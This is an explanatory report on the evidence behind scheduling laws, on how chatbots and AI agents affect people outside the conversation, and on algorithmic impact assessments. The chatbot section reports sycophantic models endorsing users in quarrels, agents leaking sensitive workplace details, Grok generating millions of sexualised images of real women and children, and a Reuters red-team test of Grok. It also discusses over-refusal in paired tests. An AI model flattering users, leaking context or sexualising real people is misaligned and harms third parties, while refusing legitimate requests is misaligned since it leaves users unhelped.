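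| Outcome | Seattle before the law | Estimated effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Less than two weeks' notice | 57% | −11 points |
| Last-minute changes without pay | 70% | −13 points |
| Good or very good sleep | 30% | +11 points |
| Very or pretty happy | 76% | +7 points |
| At least one hardship, such as hunger or unpaid bills | 60% | −10 points |
| Psychological distress | 30% | No significant effect |

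Both groups worked for the same employers, which removes many differences between companies. But the researchers had no data on schedules before 2017, so they couldn't check whether Seattle and the other cities had been on parallel trends. The effects were somewhat smaller when they compared Seattle with workers just outside the city. The researchers suggest a possible spillover, in which nearby stores changed their schedules too, but the main estimates could also be somewhat too high.

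Harknett and colleagues also predict that ending all six kinds of unpredictability they measured would raise the share of workers who sleep well from 31% to 80%. This prediction is much less certain than the results in the table, because the law removed an average of half a kind per worker and they assume that removing three would have a proportionally larger effect.

Ananat and colleagues surveyed 78 working parents by daily text message in Emeryville, a small Californian city with a similar law. According to *Fair Workweek laws in the US* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026), they found that the law made schedules less unstable and had no effect on the number of hours worked. Daily questions rely less on memory than questions about the past month, but a study this small can easily miss modest effects.

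### Five laws, and what they cost workers

Schneider and colleagues then studied the laws in Seattle, Oregon, New York City, Chicago and Philadelphia together, using surveys of 87,123 workers from 2017 to 2023. The share of workers with at least two weeks' notice rose by 13 percentage points, from 45%. The share who closed a store late and opened it the next morning, known as "clopening", fell by 8 points. The rates of cancelled and on-call shifts did not change significantly.

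Enforcement may explain much of the difference between places. The share of workers with two weeks' notice of their schedules rose by 25 percentage points in New York City but by only about 5 in Philadelphia. New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has won large settlements over schedules, although the state called its enforcement of the hiring-audit law ineffective. Complaints are more useful evidence about scheduling than about hiring because workers know when their shifts change. Since July 2025, a law has covered retail workers but not fast-food workers in the parts of Los Angeles County outside the city, according to Schneider and Harknett (2026), which could give a future study a local comparison group.

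Employers might respond to fair workweek laws by hiring fewer people or offering fewer hours. Pickens and Sojourner (2025), in *Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Labor Market Outcomes*, show that in theory these laws could either raise or lower employment. If an employer must pay for cancelling a shift, it schedules fewer people and keeps more on call, so it employs more workers with fewer hours each. If it must pay for adding a shift, it does the reverse. New York City's law imposes both penalties, and they found no effect on employment in the city's fast-food industry. Their data include restaurants outside the chains that the law covers, which would make a small effect harder to detect.

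The effect of these laws on weekly hours is less certain. Schneider and colleagues estimate a fall of 0.37 hours a week, with a standard error of 0.72, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1.8 hours to a gain of about 1.0. They found no cuts in wages or benefits. Yelowitz, in a study they cite, found that more people in four places with such laws worked part-time against their wishes, but the data did not clearly identify which workers the laws covered. This evidence makes large job losses look unlikely, but a worker who needs every hour could still lose one or two a week.

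### When colleagues have better shifts

When good shifts are limited, as when interviews are, giving one to Ana takes it from someone else. Tsai, Buell and Farronato examined this in a July 2026 working paper covering about 167,000 shifts worked by 1,189 front-of-house staff at nine restaurants in a US city. Workers first rated schedules, and they preferred regular days and more of them. They disliked very long shifts, varying hours and "clopenings", in which a worker closes the restaurant at night and opens it the next morning.

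Nordqvist (2026), in *Workers with worse shifts than their colleagues were more likely to leave*, estimates that a worker with a poor schedule had a 5.10% chance of leaving within two weeks if colleagues had better schedules, and a 2.61% chance if their schedules were poor too. If those rates held for a year, about 74% of the first group would leave, compared with 50% of the second.

These are associations, and the restaurants gave better schedules to staff who sold more per guest and were less likely to leave anyway. The researchers also ran a randomised experiment, in which being worse off than colleagues made people feel less fairly treated and less inclined to stay. But the schedules were hypothetical, as Makhana Mornings' *A better shift for one employee changes the comparison for everyone* (2026) points out, and nobody resigned. Storer, in *Workplace Stratification of Scheduling Practices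 as a Source of Social Comparison*, found a similar pattern in workers' own reports. Satisfaction fell steeply among those who felt worse treated than their colleagues, while feeling better treated brought little or no gain.

A trial of better schedules should give them to whole restaurants, since improving shifts for only half the staff could make the other half less satisfied. An evaluator who judged schedules by the number of resignations could also rate a restaurant where everyone has bad shifts above one where some people have good shifts, even though nobody at the first restaurant is better off.

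### Which results test the software

Most of these results are about schedules, whoever or whatever made them.

| Evidence | What differed between the groups | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gap experiment | Managers' practices, with the same program in every store | Steadier schedules, partly achieved by overriding the program |
| Seattle and the other laws | What employers must publish or pay for | Rules on schedules |
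| Restaurant records | The quality of workers' own and colleagues' schedules | The schedules themselves |
| Eurofound's survey | Whether a program set people's hours | The use of software, without random assignment |

None of these studies compares a program's schedules with those a manager would have made unaided, so none shows whether automation itself harms workers. A chain could test a narrower question by switching on a rule such as Ana's four-hour minimum in randomly chosen stores and comparing workers' sleep, pay and resignations with those at its other stores.

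### Children and partners

Unstable schedules can reach a worker's children through money, time and stress. A short week may leave a bill unpaid, a late shift may replace a bedtime, and a parent who doesn't know next week's hours may be more irritable. Equitable Growth's *How U.S. workers’ just-in-time schedules perpetuate racial and ethnic inequality* links unstable schedules to all three and divides their association with children's behaviour problems among them:

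total association = part through money + part through time + part through stress + remainder

The division shows which routes are plausible, but it doesn't prove that schedules cause the problems. The parent of a child with difficulties at school, for instance, may need to turn down regular shifts and take a job with erratic ones. A stressed parent may also report more misbehaviour than a calmer parent would report in the same child. A newsletter from The Shift Project (2026), which surveys American service workers, lists a further study by Neerchal and Schneider of schedules, parental stress and time spent parenting. A schedule would affect stress and parenting time more directly than it would affect a child's behaviour, so other events have less chance to influence them.

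The Gap and Seattle surveys covered only workers. They would not show that a worker's partner had given up evening work because someone had to be at home, and they might not show the lost wages if the household still paid its bills. Researchers could ask partners about their own hours, or compare children's school attendance before and after a scheduling law takes effect.

### Where to stop counting

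The effects extend beyond the household. If a late shift means that a grandmother looks after the child, she may miss a medical appointment, leaving the clinic with an empty slot. An evaluator can't follow every chain of effects, and the effects become harder to detect at each step.

Suppose steadier schedules cut the share of parents under high stress from 50 to 40%, and one child in five whose parent becomes calmer no longer has behaviour problems. The share of children with such problems then falls by only two points, say from 20 to 18%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% significance level, a simple trial needs about

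n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group. That means about 380 parents to detect the change in stress but 6,000 children to detect the change in behaviour. A trial with 380 families would probably find no significant effect on the children even though the effect was real. Stopping at the parents is a reasonable limit on measurement, but the evaluator should then list effects on children as unmeasured instead of treating them as zero.

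An evaluator who counts effects on workers' families as well as on workers may count the same harm twice. If she records £40 of lost pay and then £40 less spent on the child's food and shoes, she has counted the same money twice. But a parent's lost sleep and a child's lost evening are harms to different people, so counting both is correct.

The larger study is worth paying for if its results could change the decision. If a scheduling rule helps workers at almost no cost, evidence that it also benefits children wouldn't change the choice. That evidence could matter if the rule costs the employer a good deal and workers gain only a little. The study could also affect the decision if the rule helps workers but might harm someone at home, as when a fixed evening shift gives a mother a predictable income but means that she never puts her son to bed.

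## Chatbots and AI agents: testing effects outside the conversation

A worker may ask a chatbot to help her complain about a manager who gave her an evening shift at a day's notice. The chatbot's developer can find out whether she liked the draft, but not how the complaint affected the manager. Most recorded incidents involving generative AI harmed people who had not interacted with the system, and these people leave no ratings. Testers of a model that ranks résumés at least have a list of the applicants, but they have no such list for a general-purpose chatbot, which can affect anyone a user mentions.

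Chatbots and AI agents affect people other than their users in four main ways. They can disclose information about those people, advise users on how to treat them, produce content about them, or act towards them directly. Direct action comes mostly from AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. All four can help people as well as harm them. For example, good advice may lead a user to apologise to someone, and an agent may answer a worried customer at midnight.

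### Disclosure and the norms of a setting

Tests of disclosure mostly build on contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004 and that *PrivacyFlow* (2026) calls the de facto standard. The theory holds that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its setting. A flow has five parts: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition on which it is shared. Suppose a call-centre agent tells her team leader in confidence that she has had a miscarriage, so that he can arrange leave. If his AI assistant mentions it in an email to a client, the information is the same, but the recipient and the condition have changed. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) states that access to information does not justify every later use of it.

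According to *Loose Lips* (2026), ConfAIde and PrivacyLens, both from 2024, were early tests of language models based on this theory. Some later tests scored disclosure more crudely. *PrivacyFlow* points out that AgentDAM (2025) put the sensitive data in the task prompt and counted any use of it as a leak, regardless of who received it. Under that rule, telling a doctor about a patient's allergy could count as a leak.

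*CI-Work* (2026) tests agents on office tasks. Each task normally comes with eight pieces of background information, four essential to the message and four sensitive, and the test measures how much of each kind the agent passes on. An agent that told a client "Priya is away until Monday and Tom will cover for her" would do well on both counts, because it gives the client the essential information without saying why Priya is away. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3, and higher scores for passing on essential information were associated with more leaks (r = 0.40). Scoring leaks alone would give even a blank email a perfect score, and would therefore favour agents that say too little.

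One weakness is that GPT-5.2 both wrote the scenarios and judged the results. If it is wrong about what colleagues may tell each other, the error affects both the scenarios and the scores. A useful check would be to ask people like Priya which details they would want withheld.

The models in those results are now old, but newer ones still make such mistakes. *AgentCIScope* (2026) shows that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra and using Gmail and Google Docs breaks contextual integrity when someone in human resources asks it to send an update about a job candidate. It also finds that agents withhold obvious identifiers, such as credit card numbers, much more reliably than contextual details, such as a person's preferences. A filter that looks for card numbers would miss contextual details like those in the email about the miscarriage.

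### Advice about a quarrel

When a user asks about a quarrel, the answer may change how the user treats the other person. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophantic models, which agree with or flatter their users too much. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

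In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model over eight turns. Some talked to a sycophantic model that endorsed their behaviour, and the others to one that disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, the sycophantic model's group rated themselves about one point higher for being in the right and half a point (about 10%) lower for willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, half of this group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the other group.

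The baseline matters here too. Criticism from the disapproving model may have made people more apologetic than they would have been without any chatbot, in which case flattery explains only part of the gap. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic AI with a neutral model, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic model did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding, since someone can become less willing to apologise without blaming the other person more. But the harm from flattery is probably smaller than the comparison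 with a disapproving model suggests.

Over three weeks of use, however, people who discussed personal matters with the sycophantic model became slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with others.

Both teams questioned only the users. Neither asked the friend or partner whether the user had apologized, or whether the user owed an apology, since the friend or partner may have been at fault. An evaluator could recruit pairs of people who have fallen out, randomly assign one person in each pair a type of chatbot, and ask the other a week later how the relationship is going.

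Developers have little commercial reason to run such a study. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back. The same replies that leave somebody without an apology can therefore improve the developer's satisfaction figures. The models tested were of GPT-4o's generation, so the 51% figure may not apply to current models.

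### Sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. It produced more than 4.4 million images in nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). The article gives two estimates of how many of them were sexualised, one by the newspaper and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, by AI Forensics (2026), gives a third. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, by Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), later measured the problem over a longer period.

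| Who measured | Sample | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images, 29 December–8 January | Anyone in a sexual pose, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | About 65% |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images, published 5 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
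| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations with images, 19 February–27 March | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

X restricted the feature in January, which probably reduced the abuse a good deal, but the 65% and 3% figures are not directly comparable because they use different definitions. A picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit counts in the second row but not in the last. Fontana and colleagues also had to leave out 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available, and moderators may have removed some of those images because they were abusive.

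Such a count requires a lot of judgment. A model flagged 2,643 conversations, and one person checked them all and confirmed 1,526. The researchers could not ask the people in the pictures whether they had agreed, so they relied on the users' wording. In 1,469 cases the user referred to the person as someone else, and in 57 the user claimed to be the person shown. Private individuals made up nearly a quarter of the targets, but this figure is unreliable because the model that sorted targets by public role was right only 52% of the time. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so suspending a few accounts might have prevented many of them, which a test of the model alone would not reveal.

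Percentages can also make a rare harm look negligible. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample of 20,000 images, or 0.5%. Scaled up to all of Grok's images, that rate came to more than 23,000, with a sampling error of about 4,500 either way.

### Checking a company's promise

In January, X promised that nobody would be able to use Grok's public account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Fontana and colleagues' data come from after that date. The most common request they confirmed, in 60% of cases, was to make the person's appearance more revealing, so the restrictions were at best incomplete.

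The promise did not cover Grok's separate app and website. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot itself in January with photographs of themselves and one another, which let them avoid abusing a stranger. They invented stories in which the person shown had not consented and, in some versions, was shy or had survived abuse. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 prompts and 29 of 43 in a later round, an improvement that could easily be due to chance.

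ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests. Meta told the reporters that its tools would not make such images, and ChatGPT's reply cited privacy guidelines. On this narrow point, a published test matches what a developer says about people who aren't its users. A general promise to respect third parties is much harder to check, because someone first has to decide what counts as breaking it.

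X's own reports could not have revealed the problem. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent also took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection. A safeguard's adequacy depends partly on how it treats legitimate requests, which the Reuters test did not include.

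### A truthful complaint that may cost someone a job

Suppose a woman finds that her father's carer missed three evening visits and recorded them as completed. She asks a chatbot for a firm letter to the care agency. The carer, who is not part of the conversation, may lose her job. If the chatbot gave the carer's interests the same weight as the user's, it might soften the letter or refuse to write it.

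That would be a mistake, because a true complaint about missed visits doesn't deny the carer anything she is owed, even though it may well leave her worse off. The father and the agency's other clients are affected too. The carer can expect accuracy and a chance to reply, so the chatbot should write the firm letter, keep to what the daughter knows, leave out the carer's recent divorce, and ask the agency to investigate. It shouldn't add that the carer "routinely endangers" clients just to sound forceful.

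Now suppose the daughter says the carer came every time, but they have quarrelled and she wants the carer sacked. She asks for the same letter. A good system would decline to invent the missed visits. The two requests form a paired test, in which the harmful and legitimate versions are as similar as possible. The table shows how four imaginary models would do on 100 such pairs.

| Model | Harmful requests declined | Legitimate requests fulfilled | Pairs with both right |
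|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Fulfils everything | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Refuses half at random | 50 | 50 | About 25 |
| Usually tells them apart | 90 | 85 | 75 to 85 |

If models were ranked only by how often they refuse harmful requests, the first model would come out best, although it does not help the father. Pairing harmful requests with legitimate ones would improve the Reuters test in the same way. The rival chatbots' perfect record would be less impressive if they also refused an adult who wanted to see herself in a swimsuit she was thinking of buying. Refusals are also easy to miscount. Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times in the two rounds, but it described the request as inappropriate only seven times. At other times it returned an error, gave no answer or showed a different person.

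A model could get every paired test right and still write many false complaints, and better scoring can't fix this. The two requests in a pair differ in what the daughter admits, and a real liar would leave out the quarrel. To find out how often a model writes false complaints, someone would have to ask care agencies what their investigations found.

### When an agent bargains with someone

An agent that buys a used car for its user affects the seller and anyone else who wanted the car. A simulation can measure the effect on the seller exactly, because the tester sets the lowest price each seller would accept. Suppose that price is £5,000 and the buyer would pay up to £6,000. The tester runs 100 negotiations with human buyers and 100 with the agent.

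| | Human buyers | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed | 70 | 95 |
| Average price | £5,500 | £5,300 |
| Buyers' total gain | £35,000 | £66,500 |
| Sellers' total gain | £35,000 | £28,500 |

Buyers' gains nearly double, which is what a benchmark of service to the user would measure. Combined gains also rise, from £70,000 to £95,000, because more cars are sold. But sellers as a group lose £6,500, even though 25 more of them make a sale.

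A lower price doesn't in itself wrong the seller, who has no right to a buyer who bargains badly. Inventing a rival offer to get that price would, so the tester should also check the agent's messages for false statements. These figures also leave out any human buyer who lost the car because the agent replied within a second. To include such buyers, the simulation needs several people competing for the same cars, with the share who use agents varied from one market to another, as in the French job-search trial. Simulated sellers also don't get tired or resentful, as a real one might after answering 40 messages about a scratched bumper.

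### What 1,331 incidents involving children add

Tests of outputs can miss harms that arise from how people use a system. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or could plausibly have done so. It classifies each incident by the one failure most directly involved.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
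|---|---|---|
| How people or organisations deployed, governed or relied on the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour, such as errors or false statements | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Sexualisation and sexual exploitation together made up a third of the incidents. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images, which spread through group chats. The girls had never used the app, so age checks or warnings meant to protect its users would not have helped them.

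Jiao and colleagues conclude that model tests are necessary but can't anticipate most of the documented harm. That is plausible in direction, but the 15% doesn't measure how much harm output tests could catch. For example, the researchers classed the Almendralejo case as malicious use, but a simple test would have shown that the app undressed people in photographs. Despite the paper's title, they didn't check whether the systems had passed any benchmark. Agreement between the people coding the main failures was only moderate (0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the researchers call those results provisional. They also didn't record whether each child had used the system, so we can't tell from the study what share of the harmed children were bystanders.

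A case from a school near Baltimore is better evidence for their conclusion. A weapons detector mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. An accuracy test would count this as one false alarm, just as it would if a guard had looked at the image and dismissed it. The school could measure the risk to pupils by running drills with false alarms and counting how often anyone checks the image before calling the police.

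## Impact assessments before and during deployment

An impact assessment is meant to raise questions about a system while an organisation can still change it or decide not to use it. For example, before the school near Baltimore switched on its weapons detector, it could have asked who would look at an image before anyone called the police. At that stage there are no outcomes to measure, so most of an assessment consists of predictions.

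### From dams to algorithms

The idea of impact assessments comes from environmental law. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of a major project, such as a dam, and the alternatives to it, before they commit to the project. Opponents can go to court if the agency ignores an important effect. But the Act governs only the procedure, so an agency that has fully described the harm a dam would do may still build it.

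In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed an impact assessment for public agencies that use algorithms. An agency would tell the public which systems it had or planned to buy, assess their possible effects, let outside researchers check them, and invite comments. People affected by a system would have a way to challenge it. Canada made its own assessment mandatory under a federal directive that took effect in April 2019, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

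### What makes an assessment more than a form

A bank could file a form about its call-scoring program without changing anything. *Assembling Accountability*, a study by the American research institute Data & Society, compares impact assessments in fields such as the environment, human rights and privacy, and identifies ten components that they all share. The table applies these components to the bank.

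| Component | What the bank would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Whether a law, an agreement with the union or only the bank's own policy requires the assessment |
| Actor and forum | Who must explain the program, and who can demand answers |
| Catalysing event | What triggers the assessment, such as a new contract or a plan to link scores to pay |
| Time frame | When the work starts and when the bank repeats it |
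| Public access | Whether agents and customers can read the result |
| Public consultation | Whether they can comment before the bank decides |
| Method | Interviews, tests with different accents, absence records |
| Assessors | The bank's staff, a paid consultant or an independent outsider |
| Impact | What the assessors measure, such as error rates for each accent |
| Harms and redress | What an agent could lose, such as a bonus, and who would repay it |

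An assessment holds the bank to account only if the bank owes an explanation to somebody who can act on a bad answer. If the union can read the assessment but can't delay the program, and no regulator ever asks for it, the bank has only described its program. Timing also matters, because if the assessment starts after the bank has signed a three-year contract, a finding that the program marks down Scottish accents is unlikely to make the bank choose a different program.

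Data & Society distinguishes an impact, which an assessor can measure, from the harm a person suffers. It gives the example of a hiring algorithm with different error rates for men and women, where the difference is an impact and unfair exclusion from the job is the harm. Assessors should therefore work out what could happen to people before they choose what to measure. Measuring errors is not enough, because a system can also do harm when it works as specified. Face recognition may lead to a man's arrest if it misidentifies him, and it may deter people from joining a demonstration even if it is accurate. Data & Society found that none of the existing schemes for algorithms dealt adequately with all ten components of an impact assessment.

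### Canada's score, step by step

Canada's federal departments must assess any automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about steps to reduce it. An older version had 51 questions about risk and 34 about reducing it.

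Suppose a department plans to use a program to decide who qualifies for a disability benefit. The last column shows invented scores for it.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Benefit program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| System, including who built it | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm, including whether it can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 | 9 |
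| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Impact on rights, health, income and so on | 20 | 52 | 34 |
| Data, including personal information | 16 | 55 | 29 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 96 |

The program's raw score is 96 out of 169, or 57%. The department then adds up its mitigation score, which has a maximum of 77. If it reaches at least 80% of that maximum, which takes 62 points, it deducts 15% from the raw score:

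96 × 0.85 = 81.6, and 81.6 / 169 ≈ 48%

With 61 mitigation points, the department gets no deduction, and the score stays at 57%. The final percentage places the program in one of four levels, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the requirements for each level. The table outlines some of them.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Public notice | Who decides |
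|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None | The system may decide alone |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | That the system is in use | The system may decide alone |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Also how the system works | A person makes the final decision |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | Also how the system works | A person makes the final decision |

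One mitigation point can therefore determine whether a person has to make the final decision about a claimant's benefit. A department could also get the full deduction without consulting claimants, because consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points and the other 67 are enough.

The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on risk questions it can make a program look less risky than it is. If the department didn't know the answers behind 12 of the program's 96 points, the raw score would fall to 84, just under 50%, and the program would drop to Level II without any mitigation credit.

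A department should complete an impact assessment questionnaire when it starts designing an AI system and again before the system goes live, then publish the second version. It must also review the answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. These rules cover timing and public access better than many voluntary schemes do, but the department still assesses itself.

### What published assessments contain

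The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes a machine-learning tool for the workload of Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit. Under an earlier version of the questionnaire, the tool had a raw score of 30 and was rated Level I, so it needed no peer review, no notice to claimants and no direct human involvement in decisions. On the questionnaire, the department had selected a capability that covers categorising, processing and triaging large sets of data. A low score may be right for software that only sorts files, but sorting can have a large effect on people whose claims go to the back of the queue.

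*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examines a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads and assesses employee reviews, and finds little discussion of why the tool might cause harm. Many questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, allowed only a yes or no with no room to elaborate. The form included a question about the general type of training data. Its only question about mitigation was whether the department had documented a process for handling unexpected effects, so a reader could not learn whether that process would work. The criticism rests on a single example, and the questionnaire has become longer since.

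It is harder to tell whether any required assessments are missing than to judge the quality of the published ones. Soon after the scheme began, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The number has since grown, but as with New York City's hiring audits, a missing document doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules, because the system may be out of scope or not yet live. Researchers could compare the published assessments with Canada's federal AI register, but *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines what that register omits as well as what it reveals.

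### Article 27 and the employers it leaves out

The EU's AI Act classes many systems for hiring and managing workers as high-risk. Article 27 requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must also describe which groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must notify a regulator of the results and update the assessment when these facts change.

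The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, such as health care or housing. It also covers any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Ordinary private employers, such as retailers, warehouse operators and recruitment agencies, are normally exempt, even when they use high-risk AI to choose, monitor or dismiss staff. On the usual reading, a bank would have to assess a program that scores its borrowers but not one that scores its call-centre agents.

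Other rules partly fill the gap. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and EU data protection law requires an assessment when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. But *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, by the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), points out that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. The AI Act also doesn't cover management software that falls outside its definition of AI.

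Even the organisations that Article 27 covers have until 2 December 2027 to comply, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind, which were due to apply in August 2026.

### Two voluntary methods

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a method called HUDERIA in November 2024. Assessors first analyse the system's context to decide how much scrutiny it needs, then identify and involve the people it may affect. They rate each possible harm by its probability, its scale, how many people it would affect and whether it is reversible. For the benefit program, a wrongly refused payment that an appeal restores within a week would rate as less severe than one that leads to an eviction. Finally, they plan how to prevent or repair the harms, and repeat the process as the system changes. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, HUDERIA doesn't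 convert the answers into a fixed set of legal duties.

The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, designed its *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2023) for employers. The assessment judges a system against a charter of good work that includes fair pay, dignity, autonomy and wellbeing. Workers help identify the system's effects from the start, and the employer continues to evaluate them after deployment. This assessment would suit the bank better than a general human rights method because it directs attention to outcomes such as control over breaks. But both methods are voluntary, so the employers most likely to use them are those that already want to know how their systems affect workers.

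### Platforms must evaluate, but few countries have passed the law

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires private companies that run work platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how decisions made or supported by their automated systems affect the people who work through the platform, including their working conditions and equal treatment. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Companies must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation and give them the results. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the company must act, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off.

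A platform must also evaluate the risks of accidents, physical strain and psychological harm to workers it employs, and it may not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on them. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) outlines how workers also gain the right to get information about the systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest those decisions.

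The directive therefore provides a forum for the assessment and allows it to have consequences, but it doesn't specify a baseline for comparison. A delivery platform could report that riders' average pay rose by 3% after it introduced a new algorithm, even if pay at rival platforms rose by 6% over the same period. Workers' representatives would need access to the underlying data to notice the difference.

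Only four member states wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian news report, lists them as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only Italy, Estonia and Slovakia, and about half of the other countries were still debating bills. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that in Germany, the chamber that represents the states had recently needed to ask the government for a draft. Riders in most of the EU therefore can't yet count on a national law that requires these evaluations.

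A second law could extend such duties to conventional workplaces. The European Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act, and *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026) lists algorithmic management and AI at work among the Act's five priority areas. Aloisi and De Stefano want the Act to make employers assess risks to equality, health, autonomy and collective rights before introducing a system and throughout its use. They cite an October 2026 survey in which 42% of small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies used AI or algorithmic management.

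The Commission had not adopted the proposal by 7 December 2026. It was due to publish the proposal on 15 December, and unions were already asking for changes, according to Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026). The European Parliament and national governments would then still have to agree on a text.

### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, cover some private employers that Article 27 leaves out. They apply to companies that meet certain thresholds, such as having large revenues, and protect employees and applicants as well as customers. A company must assess the risks before it uses automated technology to replace human judgment in significant decisions such as hiring, pay or dismissal. It must also do so for software that infers a worker's performance or reliability from systematic observation,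 which could well include a call-scoring program. Companies have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before the rules took effect.

The assessment weighs risks to privacy against the benefits of using the data. The company must submit a summary to the state's privacy agency and provide the full document on request, but it doesn't have to publish the document. It may consult outsiders, including the people concerned, but doesn't have to. The assessment may therefore deal mainly with what happens to an agent's data, even if her scores increase her workload.

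The AI law that Colorado passed in 2024 focused instead on discrimination. It required deployers of high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change. The assessment had to cover known and foreseeable risks of discrimination, the data, performance measures and monitoring plans. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect and later reconsidered these duties, so the 2024 text is more useful as a model for assessments than as a guide to a Colorado employer's current obligations. New York City's hiring law is narrower than either, since it requires calculating selection rates but not studying what happens to applicants.

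### Whether deployers can assess themselves

The main criticism of impact assessments is that the deployer chooses which impacts count and benefits from finding few. Critics conclude that the harm an assessment records may differ from the harm people suffer.

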